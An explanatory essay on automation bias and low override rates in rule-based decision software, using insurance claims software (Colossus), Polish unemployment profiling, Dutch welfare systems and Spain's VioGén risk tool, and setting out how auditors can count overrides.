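# Automation bias in expert systems: why human adjusters rarely override a system's recommendation

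## Expert systems, adjusters and automation bias

An expert system is software that applies human-written rules to facts a user enters and returns a conclusion or recommendation. Insurers use such systems to value injuries, benefit agencies to work out entitlements, and courts to inform rulings. A reviewer, such as an adjuster, caseworker or judge, is usually allowed to accept or reject the result. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. A reviewer who works this way can approve thousands of recommendations without checking any of them.

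In an everyday injury claim, a driver suffers whiplash when another car hits his from behind, sees a doctor and a physical therapist for four months, and then claims against the other driver's insurer. The insurer's adjuster, the employee who investigates and values claims and negotiates payment, collects his medical records and enters the details into claims software. Romano and Hunter (2012), in *Low Ball*, name Colossus as the most widely used program of this kind. By their account, the adjuster enters codes for the injury and the prognosis, along with the number of visits to each type of practitioner, and the program returns a high and a low figure, usually about 20 percent apart. Romano had been the insurer Allstate's leading in-house expert on Colossus and was writing for a consumer advocacy group, so the account is well informed but partisan.

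The Consumer Federation of America's notice to claimants, *Some Auto Insurers May Be Underpaying Bodily Injury Claims*, gives a sample range of $8,000 to $10,000 for general damages, meaning pain, suffering and anguish. The adjuster offers the driver $8,500. The adjuster must still judge lost wages, shared fault and the credibility of witnesses. Under a 2010 agreement with state insurance regulators, Allstate promised to tell claimants that the Colossus figure was "only one factor among many" in its adjusters' evaluation.

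Suppose the claim is really worth $14,000, because a neurologist's letter in the file predicts years of pain. To pay that amount, the adjuster has to read the letter and form her own estimate of the claim's worth, independent of the software. She has to notice that her figure falls outside the software's range and conclude that the software is wrong, not her. She also needs a reason she can defend, the authority to act on it, and the willingness to spend time on one file that she could use to close three others. If she does all this and the insurer pays $14,000, she has made an override, which is a reviewer's final decision that departs from the system's recommendation. A settlement of $9,200 would be agreement, since it falls inside the range.

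### Rules, facts and a conclusion

Timmer and Rietveld (2019), in *Rule-Based Systems for Decision Support and Decision-Making in Dutch Legal Practice*, describe the parts of a legal expert system. The user fills in a questionnaire. A knowledge base holds what the experts in the field know, and a component called the inference engine applies logical rules to it. Each rule has the form "if these facts hold, conclude this". Three invented rules are enough to value the driver's whiplash:

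1. If the injury is whiplash and treatment lasted more than 90 days, then the injury is moderate.
2. If the injury is moderate and the doctor expects symptoms to continue, then the severity score is 40 points.
3. If the claim arose in a region where a point is worth $250, then the top of the range is the score times $250, and the bottom is 20 percent lower.

The rules form a chain in which the conclusion of one supplies a condition of the next. Forty points at $250 each make $10,000, the top of the range, and 20 percent less is $8,000, the bottom. If the adjuster instead chooses "resolved" as the prognosis, Rule 2 no longer applies, and if a companion rule gives resolved injuries 24 points, the range drops to $4,800 to $6,000. The adjuster can check her choice of prognosis against the medical records. She has no comparable way to check whether $250 is a fair price for a point or whether 90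 days is a sensible threshold, because other people set those values before the claim arrived.

A developer who builds a model that learns from data writes no such rules. She supplies thousands of past claims and the sums paid, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its estimates come close to those sums. Timmer and Rietveld treat the difference in transparency as fundamental, since a specialist can follow a rule-based system from input to result, but nobody can fully trace how a neural network reached a particular answer. They add that a complex rule-based system may still look like a black box to a lay user, and may contain errors or biases. An adjuster is in much the same position if her employer shows her the range but not the rules. Claims software also makes some use of past data, since the people who set its money values compare its output with the insurer's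 earlier settlements, a process known as tuning.

Researchers had applied rule-based programs to claims work by the mid-1980s. At the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Waterman and Peterson (1985), in *Evaluating Civil Claims*, studied how lawyers and adjusters valued product-liability cases and used what they learned to build a program called LDS. They said they wanted to help researchers and litigators understand how claims are evaluated. Peterson (1983), in *New Tools for Reducing Civil Litigation Expenses*, had already presented rule-based modelling to insurers' claims departments as one of four computer methods, most not yet widely used, that might cut their costs.

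Enthusiasm for legal expert systems was high in the 1980s and then faded. The systems were costly to maintain and, as Timmer and Rietveld recount, worked best where rules and inputs were fairly simple. Full automation suits decisions that depend on objective, yes-or-no facts, such as whether a car exceeded the speed limit, and the Dutch government issues traffic penalties that way. How much four months of neck pain is worth is not a fact of that kind, which is a good reason to keep a person in the process, but it doesn't settle what that person can usefully do.

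### The user as a filter

Many designers in the 1980s expected the machine to solve the problem and the user to catch its mistakes. *Cognitive Technologies*, a 1985 article in *AI Magazine* by Woods, criticized this arrangement. Woods, who worked on human-machine systems at the engineering company Westinghouse, described a hypothetical computer consultant. The user starts a session, and the machine controls data gathering and offers a solution. The user may ask for an explanation, then accepts or overrides the solution. Designers judged such a machine by whether its solutions were "usually" correct, and they left the user two jobs, entering the data and filtering out bad solutions.

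When users declined the machine's advice, designers in this tradition tended to see a problem of acceptance, which they hoped to fix with a better interface or added conveniences. Woods cites one proposal to let doctors enter the facts they thought important even if the program didn't use them. Doctors would have felt consulted without having any effect on the recommendation.

Woods's main objection concerned authority. The user is responsible for the outcome and may in principle override the system, but in practice can only accept or reject its solution. Woods called this a responsibility/authority double-bind, in which users either routinely reject the machine's output or give up their own responsibility for the decision. They may never override "if the cost of an error in overriding is too high". People who refer a problem to a human specialist generally hand over authority and responsibility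 together, whereas the computer consultant took over the problem-solving but left the user responsible. In a claims office, an adjuster who follows the system and underpays a claim at $9,000 might point to its recommendation, but one who overrides it and overpays at $14,000 can point only to her own judgement.

The other objection was that nobody knew whether people could do the filtering. Woods proposed treating this as a signal detection problem, using a method from psychology that separates two things a simple count mixes together. One is sensitivity, the person's ability to tell a correct solution from an incorrect one. The other is the response criterion, the amount of evidence a person needs before accepting or rejecting a solution, given the consequences of each kind of mistake. An adjuster who cannot recognise a bad range and an adjuster who recognises it but demands overwhelming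 proof before objecting will both rarely override the system. Training might help the first adjuster but would not help the second.

Woods noted that having users solve the problem independently and then compare answers duplicates the machine's work and leaves the double-bind in place. In a claims office, it would also use up the time the software was supposed to save. Filtering also takes expertise, which people acquire by solving problems, and the machine now does that for them. Users could not count on seeing the machine's reasoning either. Woods had heard commercial developers worry that if they displayed the rules behind each answer, competitors would collect enough of them to build a similar product.

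Woods concluded that human and machine together might perform no better than the machine alone, and possibly worse. He based this on mathematical models in which an automated detector and a person make decisions in series. In those models, the detector's output quickly becomes less useful to the person once the detector leans towards one answer, even when it discriminates well. This is relevant to any claims program whose figures are consistently low or high. However, Woods was writing about a hypothetical system and did not test a real one. He said that developers had built expert systems on this plan, but left readers to judge how many actual products matched his description.

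Claims software, as Romano and Hunter describe it, closely matches this pattern: the adjuster enters the data and receives a range. The pattern also persists in medicine. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes the conventional medical system in nearly the same terms, with the program producing an output that the clinician accepts, rejects or modifies.

### Automation bias, its errors and complacency

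Psychologists studying aviation coined the term "automation bias" for the failure of this filter. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights in computerised cockpits, and wrote of people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and here the pilot or adjuster accepts the machine's output instead of investigating.

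Other sources, including *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), define automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system. This common definition makes the bias hard to measure, because researchers must know how much reliance would have been right before they can say that a person relied too much. The older definition describes how someone reaches a decision, so a person can show the bias and still be correct every time, as long as the system is correct.

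When the system is wrong, the shortcut produces one of two errors, which Skitka defines in *Automation*, a report to NASA. A commission error happens when someone follows an automated directive without verifying it, or despite contrary indications from other sources. For example, a colleague mistakenly enters "resolved" as the prognosis, and the adjuster makes an offer inside the resulting low range even though the neurologist's letter in the file predicts years of pain. An omission error happens when someone fails to notice a problem because the system did not detect it. For example, the driver's records mention ringing in his ears since the crash, but the questionnaire has no question about hearing, and the adjuster stops investigating once she has completed it.

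Complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, means checking a system too little because it has seemed reliable. An adjuster who stops opening the medical records for small claims because the last two hundred ranges looked plausible is complacent, whether or not any of those claims contains a mistake. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found complacency where people handle several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention, which seems to fit an adjuster with a full caseload. A lighter caseload might not be enough, though. Lyell and Coiera's review, *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017), found automation bias in single tasks as well, typically diagnosis, where checking the answer is complicated. Valuing pain is also complicated to check, because an adjuster has no equivalent of the gauge a pilot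 can compare with a warning.

### What a low override rate can mean

The override rate is the number of overrides divided by all the recommendations a reviewer could have changed. A low rate cannot establish automation bias by itself, because the rate counts outcomes and automation bias is a way of reaching them. For example, two adjusters could each handle 100 claims and override three. One reads every file and writes down a value before she looks at the system's range. The other accepts each range on sight and makes her three overrides only because the claimants' lawyers threatened to sue. Both have an override rate of 3 percent, but only the second shows deference, which means accepting a recommendation without checking it, whether or not it is correct.

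Telling the two adjusters apart takes evidence about how they worked. *Check the box!*, a study of software that preselects job applicants, accordingly treats automation bias as a matter of verification intensity, or how thoroughly people check. Laboratory researchers also have the advantage of knowing the right answer. Skitka told her participants that their gauges were always accurate and the automated aid was not, so anyone who followed the aid when it contradicted the gauges had made a commission error. Claims offices seldom have such a clear standard for judging decisions. Most of what the public knows about overrides of claims software comes from former insiders, lawsuits and consumer advocates, and even the common belief that adjusters rarely override needs checking against actual counts.

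A low override rate needs no further explanation if the system's recommendations are sound. If a fair number are wrong and adjusters still accept them, there are three likely causes, each of which needs a different fix.

Adjusters may rarely override the system because their own inputs leave them little to dispute. Once an adjuster has chosen the codes and answered the fixed questions, the rules determine the range, and she no longer sees whatever the questions left out. She would agree with the output because she supplied the facts behind it. If so, more time or better training would change little unless it led her back to the original records or gave her access to the rules and money values.

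The reviewer may instead lack the knowledge or attention to object. Romano and Hunter report that insurers using these programs could hire less experienced staff, because the software does much of the decision-making. An adjuster who has never valued a claim unaided has no estimate of their own to compare with the software's range. If this is the main cause, experienced adjusters with time to read should catch many more seeded errors (wrong recommendations that a tester has deliberately mixed in with the others).

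Employers may also penalise adjusters who object. The Consumer Federation of America says that adjusters sometimes receive incentives for settling at or near the Colossus range. If this pressure explains why they rarely override the system, adjusters would mark a range as wrong in a confidential exercise but still pay it on a live claim.

Kahn and colleagues similarly divide the influences on automation bias into the user, the technical design and the organisation, but one of their examples is hard to classify. The British Post Office wrongfully prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters, who ran its local branches, because it relied on a faulty accounting system. Kahn and colleagues class this as a notable case of automation bias, while a researcher they quote called it a "gross failure of management". Both descriptions fit an organisation in which the computer's figures went unchallenged for years.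 Choosing between them requires knowing who doubted the figures and what happened to those who said so.

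## How codes and fixed questions produce the recommendation

An adjuster who values a claim with Colossus is the last of several people to influence the settlement range it recommends. The vendor and its insurance clients have already decided how severe each type of injury is, and managers at her own company have decided how many dollars each unit of severity is worth. She decides which injury the claimant has and how well he has recovered. If the range looks wrong to her, she can revisit only those two decisions.

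*Low Ball*, the consumer group's report by Romano and Hunter, gives the most detailed public account of the process and draws on Romano's time in charge of tuning at Allstate. A vice president of the vendor, Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC), described the product more favourably in an article published by CLM, an organisation for claims professionals, saying that Colossus can "help increase consistency and reduce subjectivity in the claims evaluation process". That aim is reasonable, because two adjusters working unaided might value the same sprained neck at $5,000 and $12,000, and the claimant's payment would then depend on which adjuster handled the file.

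An Australian government insurer that was losing money commissioned Colossus in 1988 to reduce claim payments, and CSC acquired the program in 1996. According to Nolo's *How the Colossus Computer Program Estimates Accident Settlement Values*, a legal guide for claimants, CSC merged with a division of Hewlett Packard in 2017 to form DXC Technology, which still owned and licensed Colossus in March 2024.

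It is harder to establish how much Colossus has changed, because its successive owners have treated its workings as trade secrets. Romano and Hunter report that CSC added steps to the tuning analysis in 2006, but they call the changes superficial. Romano recalls a meeting that year where people discussed how the additions would make Colossus harder for regulators to assess. Romano and Hunter counted about 600 injury codes in 2012. Nolo gives a range of 600 to 720, plus more than 12,000 other factors, a few dozen of which are likely to matter in any one claim. Nolo also says that the program recommends more for claimants whose lawyers are willing to go to court. Romano and Hunter don't mention this factor, and Nolo describes its own summary as what is "known, or widely believed to be known". Romano's description is therefore a good guide to the 2012 program but a less certain guide to the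 current version.

### How the insurer sets the values

An insurer that buys a licence starts with a benchmark session. CSC asked the company to pick experienced adjusters who knew particular parts of the country, and gave them hypothetical claims to value. The adjusters discussed each claim until they agreed on a figure, and those figures set the software's initial tuning. At this stage, the software passes on the judgement of the insurer's best adjusters to everyone else.

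The insurer then runs a closed-file study. It enters a sample of settled injury claims into Colossus and compares the program's recommendations with the amounts it paid. If the two are close, the program reproduces the company's past practice. If the insurer wants to pay less than before, it can lower the values until the study projects the saving it wants.

CSC's documents confirm that insurers could tune Colossus to seek savings. The documents became public through *Hensley v. Computer Sciences Corporation*, a class action against insurers and software vendors, and Romano and Hunter quote them at length. A 1996 manual based the tuning decision on "desired projected savings, tuning analysis, and management philosophy". CSC's director of Colossus services testified that an insurer seeking a 15 percent saving could set the tuning to potentially achieve it. The testimony doesn't show how many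 insurers used the software this way.

The system uses two numbers to convert an injury into a dollar amount. Each injury code, such as the often-used 7A01 for whiplash of the neck, has a severity value in points. The insurer then assigns a dollar amount to each point, which can differ by "economic region": a state, a county, a zip code or the area that one claims office covers. Permanent impairments have separate values. CSC and representatives of the insurers agreed on changes to the codes and severity values at an annual meeting, but insurers set their own dollar amounts and signed an agreement with CSC accepting responsibility for them.

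### From the medical file to the consultation report

The adjuster begins with the claimant's medical records, which she may summarise on a form called a dissection sheet. For a common injury such as whiplash, she can use a short set of screens. For a more complicated injury, she uses a longer "directed interview", which includes a body diagram to help her find the right code. She enters the injury codes, the number of visits, and details such as medication, diagnostic tests, hospital admissions and gaps in treatment.

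She also chooses a final prognosis code for each medical specialty. Romano and Hunter call this choice critical because it drives the amount Colossus recommends. A code meaning that the complaint continues and the patient will need further treatment produces a higher figure than one meaning that no complaint remains.

When the adjuster has finished, Colossus generates a report called a consultation. It contains separate ranges for general damages, the gross settlement and the final settlement, and adjusters typically work from the final settlement range. The program's valuation is only part of that final figure, because the adjuster supplies the medical bills, the lost wages and any share of fault. If she decides the claimant was 10 percent to blame, a recommended maximum of $10,000 becomes $9,000.

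The system can use only facts that have a field. In the whiplash case, the neurologist's letter may describe in detail what the driver can no longer do, but it affects the range only through the adjuster's choice of "symptoms continue" instead of "resolved". The ringing in the driver's ears has no field, so it doesn't affect the range.

Some facts don't reach the calculation even though the software has a field for them. Romano and Hunter say that insurers can prohibit adjusters from entering permanent impairment ratings or the likelihood of future medical visits, both of which would raise the figure. Insurers can also require adjusters to run the medical bills through a separate pricing program first and enter the reduced amounts. Other facts get lost before the insurer is involved. Nolo warns claimants that Colossus will lack the information it needs if their doctor keeps hasty records.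 If the doctor's notes omit an injury, an adjuster who checks the range against them would not find the omission.

### One injury, four ranges

Some invented numbers show how much these choices matter. Suppose the driver with whiplash lives in a region where a severity point is worth $200. His injury scores 40 points, so the top of the range is $8,000. The bottom is 20 percent lower, at $6,400.

The insurer then tunes the region down by 20 percent. The driver's neck injury still scores 40 points, but each point is now worth $160, so the range becomes $5,120 to $6,400. The top of the new range is the bottom of the old one. A $6,300 offer would have been below the range last month, but this month it looks generous. An adjuster who stays within the range won't see the change unless she enters the same facts before and after the re-tuning and compares the results.

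Now suppose the adjuster enters "resolved" as the prognosis, and this reduces the score from 40 points to 24, as in the companion rule from the previous section.

| Value of a point | Symptoms continue (40 points) | Resolved (24 points) |
|---|---|---|
| $200, before tuning down | $6,400 to $8,000 | $3,840 to $4,800 |
| $160, after tuning down | $5,120 to $6,400 | $3,072 to $3,840 |

With these numbers, the milder code cuts the recommendation by 40 percent, twice as much as the re-tuning does. Together, the two changes reduce the maximum from $8,000 to $3,840. The wrong code is easier to detect, since anyone who reads the neurologist's letter can see that the injury has not resolved, but it affects only one claimant, while the re-tuning affects everyone in the region. Neither change adds to the override count if the adjuster settles within the range she sees.

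The 20 percent in the example has some basis in practice. According to an Allstate memo quoted by Romano and Hunter, Colossus "was tuned about 20% less" than the company's regions had averaged. A CSC presentation gave average savings of 19.8 percent. But the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which sold a competing product, described the industry's usual 20 percent figure as "a mixture of folklore and performance".

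State regulators who examined Allstate were less critical than the consumer group. They found that it had not tuned Colossus consistently between regions, but according to the president of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, they found no convincing evidence that it was using the program to underpay claims systematically. The Consumer Federation of America replied that the regulators seemed to have ignored evidence that it was. The two sides disagree partly about what a fair payment is. Tuning the program below past settlements underpays claimants if those settlements were fair, but an insurer may believe that its adjusters used to pay too much and that the lower tuning corrects this. The memo shows that Allstate once aimed below its own averages, but not which figure was right.

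Consistency also doesn't show that the payouts are right, because a region in which every point is worth $160 is as consistent as one in which every point is worth $200. CSC's staff knew that consistency and savings were different selling points. A guide for its consultants suggested saying "consistency" or "benefit" instead of "savings", because senior managers at the insurers disliked the word "savings". In a 2005 email, someone at CSC doubted that clients had spent millions of dollars on Colossus "just to get consistent".

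### How settlements feed back into the tuning

In principle, overrides could correct a range that is too low. Insurers periodically re-tune Colossus, some of them every year, using their recent settlements in each region. They divide the amount paid by the top of the recommended range to get a "payment rate", and aim for 1.00. If adjusters regularly found the range too low and paid more, the payment rate would rise above 1.00, and the insurer would have a reason to increase the value of a point.

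The weakness is a step called scrubbing, in which the insurer removes unsuitable claims from the sample before it calculates anything. Some removals make sense. If a driver's policy covers only $25,000, a payment of $25,000 may reflect the policy limit more than the injury. But Romano and Hunter also list settlements more than 50 percent above or below the recommendation as candidates for removal. An insurer can plot its settlements on a graph and pick out those that lie far from the line. These would include a claim that an adjuster settled far above the range because she had read the file and thought the range was badly wrong.

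Suppose ten drivers have the same injury and the insurer has already tuned the top of the range down from $8,000 to $6,400. Eight adjusters settle at $6,400. The other two read the medical records closely and pay $10,000. The average payment is $7,120 and the payment rate is 1.11, which suggests the values are about 11 percent too low. But $10,000 is 56 percent above the recommendation, so the insurer can drop both claims. The payment rate is then 1.00, and the insurer leaves the tuning unchanged. Against the original maximum, the two settlements would have been only 25 percent too high and would have stayed in the sample. Tuning the program down therefore makes it easier to exclude settlements above its recommendation as outliers.

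Some insurers also leave out claims that went to a jury. Romano and Hunter object that a verdict is the ultimate measure of what a claim is worth. An insurer might answer that claims that reach a jury are unusual and a poor guide to the rest, but outsiders couldn't judge that answer without seeing which claims it removed. Regulators who examined Allstate found that its regional managers had too much freedom over tuning and that some had omitted important data such as jury verdicts. Allstate's 2010 agreement with the regulators listed the claims that its tuning audit could leave out, and CLM's summary of that list does not include distance from the recommendation as a reason.

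Even a complete sample can pull the values down. Adjusters who stay within the range pay no more than its top and usually somewhat less. Suppose they settle at an average of $7,200, the midpoint of a range from $6,400 to $8,000. The payment rate is 0.90, and an insurer that re-tunes to reach 1.00 will lower the top to $7,200. The new midpoint is $6,480. If nothing else changes, the values fall by another tenth each time the insurer repeats the exercise. This example is hypothetical, and in practice other things change. For example, some claimants' lawyers hold out for more than the maximum, and adjusters find ways to raise the range.

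### Choosing the code to get the figure

The best evidence that adjusters do this comes from ISO, which wanted insurers to buy its own program, Claims Outcome Advisor. In a discussion paper sent to potential clients after December 2000, ISO said that Colossus saved insurers about 20 percent at first, but that most later saved only 1 to 7 percent. Adjusters settled within the range during the trial period. Over time, they learned which answers produced a higher figure, and many told ISO that they knew "how to outsmart Colossus".

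ISO's percentages deserve caution because it had an obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. It promised that its own product would stop the practice by recording every assessment, so the program could alert a supervisor if an adjuster ran the same claim eight or ten times in search of a higher number. Still, the behaviour is plausible, and adjusters had a simple motive if they wanted the figure they needed to settle the claim, as ISO wrote.

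An adjuster who thinks the whiplash claim is worth $8,000, when the tuned-down range stops at $6,400, can pay that amount in two ways. She can go above the range, which is an override. Or she can choose a more serious code that scores 50 points instead of 40, which raises the top of the range to $8,000, and settle "in range". The driver receives the same money either way, but in the second case the insurer's records show that the adjuster agreed with the software, even though she changed the code because she disagreed with its recommendation.

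Adjusters can use the same discretion to reduce a payment. In an example from Romano and Hunter, a radiologist reports a herniated disc in a patient's neck, and the treating specialist agrees. The insurer has trained its adjuster to check whether the report says that the disc is compressing the spine. The report doesn't say this, so the adjuster may enter a soft-tissue injury, which has a much lower value. The adjuster, who has no medical training, has then in effect replaced two doctors' diagnosis, and any payment within the lower range will count as accepting the recommendation.

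In both examples, the adjuster uses her discretion before the system makes its recommendation. The definition of an override compares the final decision with the system's final output, so it leaves out the choices she made to produce that output. An insurer could have an override rate of zero while its adjusters raise or lower half of their claims by choosing different codes. To find these decisions, an auditor needs the earlier versions of each consultation as well as the last one. Romano and Hunter note that Colossus can save every revision if the insurer sets it up to do so. Even then, a changed code could be an honest correction, a workaround or a response to a superior's instruction, and only the medical records can show whether the new code fits the injury.

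### Polish job centres

The Polish government's job centres used a similar design between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by the researcher Jędrzej Niklas, the first profile was for people who could find work fairly quickly, and the second, which received most of the resources, was for people who needed more help. The third was for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction. They were also supposed to receive help, but the job centres had little to offer them.

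The profile depended on 24 pieces of information. Eight, including age, gender, disability and length of unemployment, came from the person's registration. A clerk supplied the other 16 after an interview. The questions sounded open, but the clerk had to translate each reply into a preset answer. For the main obstacle to returning to work, the clerk had to choose one of 22 options, even if the person was caring for a sick parent and lived far from the nearest bus stop.

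The person being interviewed could not easily object to the translation. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* recounts that the ministry advised clerks to hide the questionnaire and its preset answers because it feared that unemployed people would manipulate the result.

The software used a formula that the clerk did not see. It gave each answer, or combination of answers, between 0 and 8 points, with more points for poorer job prospects. It added the points into two totals, one for the person's "distance from the labour market" and one for "readiness" to enter it. It then multiplied these totals by fixed coefficients and compared the result with cut-off values to select a profile.

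Mazur and her co-authors compared the questionnaire with the law behind it and found that it did well more than translate the law into code. The regulation listed 15 factors, such as a person's reasons for registering, and left the job centres to weigh them case by case. The questionnaire fixed the weights and accepted only one main reason for registering. It also treated willingness to work without a contract as a sign of a good attitude, although Polish labour law requires a written contract.

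Officials had calibrated the formula so that about 20 percent of unemployed people would fall into the first profile, 60 percent into the second and 20 percent into the third. They later changed the target to 15, 70 and 15 percent, and expected this to affect the classification of more than a tenth of the unemployed. Such changes are the Polish equivalent of tuning. A clerk who entered the same answers about the same person before and after the change could get a different profile, and nothing on the screen would explain why. The targets had little to do with evidence about individual needs. In a separate analysis, *Are the algorithms misleading?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) concluded that the developers had fitted the formula to assumptions made in advance.

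Clerks could change the profile if they gave a reason, but they rarely did so. AlgorithmWatch cites early statistics in which clerks overrode the result in just under 1 in 100 cases, and Mazur and her co-authors put corrections below 4 percent. A figure of about 0.6 percent also circulates. It is compatible with the early statistics, but it is safer to say that the rate was under 1 percent at first and under 4 percent by a later account.

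These numbers do not mean that staff thought the profiles were right. In an official evaluation, 44 percent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 percent wanted the system changed. The survey doesn't show how many profiles clerks thought were wrong, since an office can dislike a system and still agree with most of its results. But Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, drew on interviews, documents and statistics and found that clerks were reluctant to override the algorithm even though they were critical of it. Some worked around it without openly correcting it, and Mazur and her co-authors add that caseworkers sometimes used the data they entered to influence the profile. A clerk who thought a woman belonged in the second profile could choose answers that would put her there. No override would be recorded, just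 as none is recorded when an adjuster picks a 50-point code.

The scheme ended because of how the government had authorised it. The digital rights group Fundacja Panoptykon (2016) had criticised its lack of transparency and its discriminatory criteria, and gone to court to obtain the questions and scoring rules. The Commissioner for Human Rights challenged the law before the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified in statute which personal data the system could use, instead of leaving this to a ministerial regulation. The ruling was procedural and did not depend on whether the clerks' review was real. Poland's Supreme Audit Office also found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. The government abolished profiling in June 2019, according to *Profiling help for an unemployed person*.

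### Dutch income support

Poland's questionnaire departed from the law it was supposed to apply. Even correct rules would not have been enough to protect the applicants, because the answers fed into them can still be wrong. In *The use of legal knowledge-based systems in public administration* (2002), de Bruin, Prakken and colleagues set aside faults in a program's rules or reasoning and looked at what else could lead to an incorrect decision. From the existing literature, they identified five possible causes, all involving the interaction between the program and its user. They then used these as a checklist to look for risks in a system that processed income support claims in a Dutch municipality. Their small case study illustrated how to use the checklist but did not measure how often each cause led to a wrong decision.

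An audit should therefore check how caseworkers enter information as well as whether the rules are correct. Lawyers could compare every rule in such a program with the statute, find no mistakes, and still miss a caseworker who misunderstands what "household" means in a question. To look for such problems, auditors can give several caseworkers the same paper file and have each enter it separately. If the program returns different answers, the difference must come from what they entered.

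In the 1980s, Dutch municipalities declined to adopt an expert system called Tessec, even though several studies had shown that it could improve decisions under the country's General Assistance Act. By 2002, a very similar group of programs, the MR-systems, was in wide use (Svensson, 2002). Because the programs were so similar, Svensson attributes the change to a shift in attitudes towards the role of legislation.

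Dutch caseworkers still use rule-based software of this kind. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines Avola, a program that applies the written rules on welfare eligibility in one municipality. Legal experts validate the rules, and the caseworker has the final say. The paper's safety analysis includes a hypothetical failure in which an entry in a government database is out of date. Avola applies the correct rule to the outdated entry, the caseworker trusts the result because the program seems only to "implement the law", and an eligible person loses benefits.

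Finding out how often it happens would require counting errors. Avola's developer receives incident reports, but the municipality did not track error metrics. In its assessment of Avola's effect on fundamental rights, the municipality acknowledged that mistakes occur but called them "so marginal that no number can be attached to" them. Without an error count, it cannot tell whether its caseworkers accept Avola's results because the results are correct or because nobody has checked the underlying facts.

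## How often people override, and how to count it

An auditor counts overrides by comparing the software's recommendation with the reviewer's final decision in each case. This is easier than counting errors, because nobody has to establish the right answer. But the override rate can triple depending on what the auditor counts as an override, which cases the auditor includes in the denominator, and which recommendation the auditor uses when a reviewer ran the software several times.

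### A counting procedure

When a system returns a category, such as a risk level, any change counts as an override, but when it returns a range for a claim, the auditor needs a rule for which payments to count. If the range ends at $10,000 and the adjuster pays $10,050, the extra $50 may only be rounding at the end of a negotiation. The auditor can allow a margin, say 5 percent beyond either end of the range, and count only payments outside it. She should choose the margin before she sees the results and also publish the count with no margin, because a generous one would hide an experienced adjuster's small, regular corrections.

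Claimants also influence what the insurer pays. A driver who needs money quickly may accept $7,000 when the software recommended $8,000 to $10,000. The payment is an override by definition, even if the adjuster agreed with the recommended range. If she wrote down her own valuation before negotiating, the auditor can compare both her valuation and the payment with the range.

The denominator of an override rate should include only recommendations that the reviewer could have changed. An adjuster who pays the policy limit because the recommendation exceeds it, or who pays a sum that a jury has set, hasn't made a choice, so such claims should be left out.

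Upward and downward overrides need separate totals. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (2021) covers 40,539 people in Ontario assessed with the province's scale for the risk of reoffending. Staff overrode the result in 15.4 percent of cases, or about 6,240 people, and 94.1 percent of those changes raised the risk category. Staff raised the category for about 14.5 percent of everyone assessed and lowered it for less than 1 percent. The scale may underestimate risk, or staff may fear the consequences of marking someone too low. Either way, the 15.4 percent total overstates an offender's chance of having his category lowered. Each direction also needs its own denominator, because staff cannot lower the category of someone already in the lowest one.

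The auditor must then look for inputs that reviewers re-entered until the output changed, because these workarounds are not recorded as overrides. She can compare the payment with both the first and last recommended ranges if the log records every version, including the time and the fields changed.

Suppose an insurer closes 1,000 claims in a year. A jury or the policy limit fixed the amount in 100 of them, which leaves 900. In 45 of these, the payment was more than 5 percent outside the final range, so the override rate is 5 percent. Dividing by all 1,000 claims would wrongly give 4.5 percent. Without the 5 percent margin, 72 payments were outside the range, or 8 percent. In another 90 claims, according to the log, the adjuster saw a range, changed a code and paid an amount that fits the new range but not the old one. Adjusters therefore departed from the software's first range in 135 claims,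 or 15 percent.

The audit should report the 5 and 15 percent figures together, because some of the 90 changed codes will be honest corrections rather than workarounds.

Chance can also distort the override rate found in a small audit. Three overrides in a random sample of 100 claims are compatible with a true rate from about 1 to 8.5 percent. With 30 in 1,000, the range narrows to about 2 to 4 percent. A percentage should therefore always come with its numerator, its denominator and the period it covers, but few published figures include all three.

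### Two low rates from Spain

Spanish police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. An officer fills in a form, and the algorithm returns one of five risk levels, from "not appreciated" to "extreme". The level determines the woman's protection, which ranges from occasional, discreet police checks at the lowest levels to an alarm button at the highest.

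The usual figure is that officers leave the algorithm's rating unchanged in 95 percent of cases. Eticas' outside audit, *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022), attributes it to a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* also cites a 2014 study. Martínez Cristóbal, in a 2026 article, says that police changed only about 5 percent of the ratings and attributes this finding to outside audits, citing Eticas. All three sources therefore seem to depend on one study that is now twelve years old.

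Its author, Zurita Bayona, was also close to the system. *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, a book on VioGén by González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, lists Zurita Bayona as a collaborator, and López Ossorio has been in charge of VioGén from its early stages. That doesn't make the figure wrong, and insiders are often the only people with access to the records.

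A decade later, Spanish officials gave a similar number, saying that police accept the scores about 95 percent of the time (New York Times reporting carried by The Star, *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her*, 2024). They may have made a fresh count or repeated the old one. None of these accounts gives the number of overrides or assessments alongside the percentage, although the Interior Ministry had recorded more than 5.4 million assessments by July 2022. The ministry's security department set a new assessment protocol in January 2025 (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, *Instrucción 1/2025*, 2025), so even the later figure describes an earlier procedure.

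The direction of the changes is unclear too. Martínez Cristóbal says that officers may raise the level but never lower it, and that they must write an additional report to justify disagreeing. If that is right, the 5 percent contains only upward changes, and an officer who thinks the level is too high has no way to record the disagreement. The denominator should then exclude cases already at "extreme", which officers cannot raise.

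At least one known case doesn't fit that rule. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) recounts that the algorithm rated a woman's risk as "low" and that officers of the Civil Guard, a national police force, marked it "not appreciated" without further inquiry. In September 2020, a Spanish court held the Interior Ministry liable for failing to protect her properly. Either the rules once allowed officers to lower the level or these officers lowered it anyway. An auditor would have to check which rules applied in each period before choosing a denominator.

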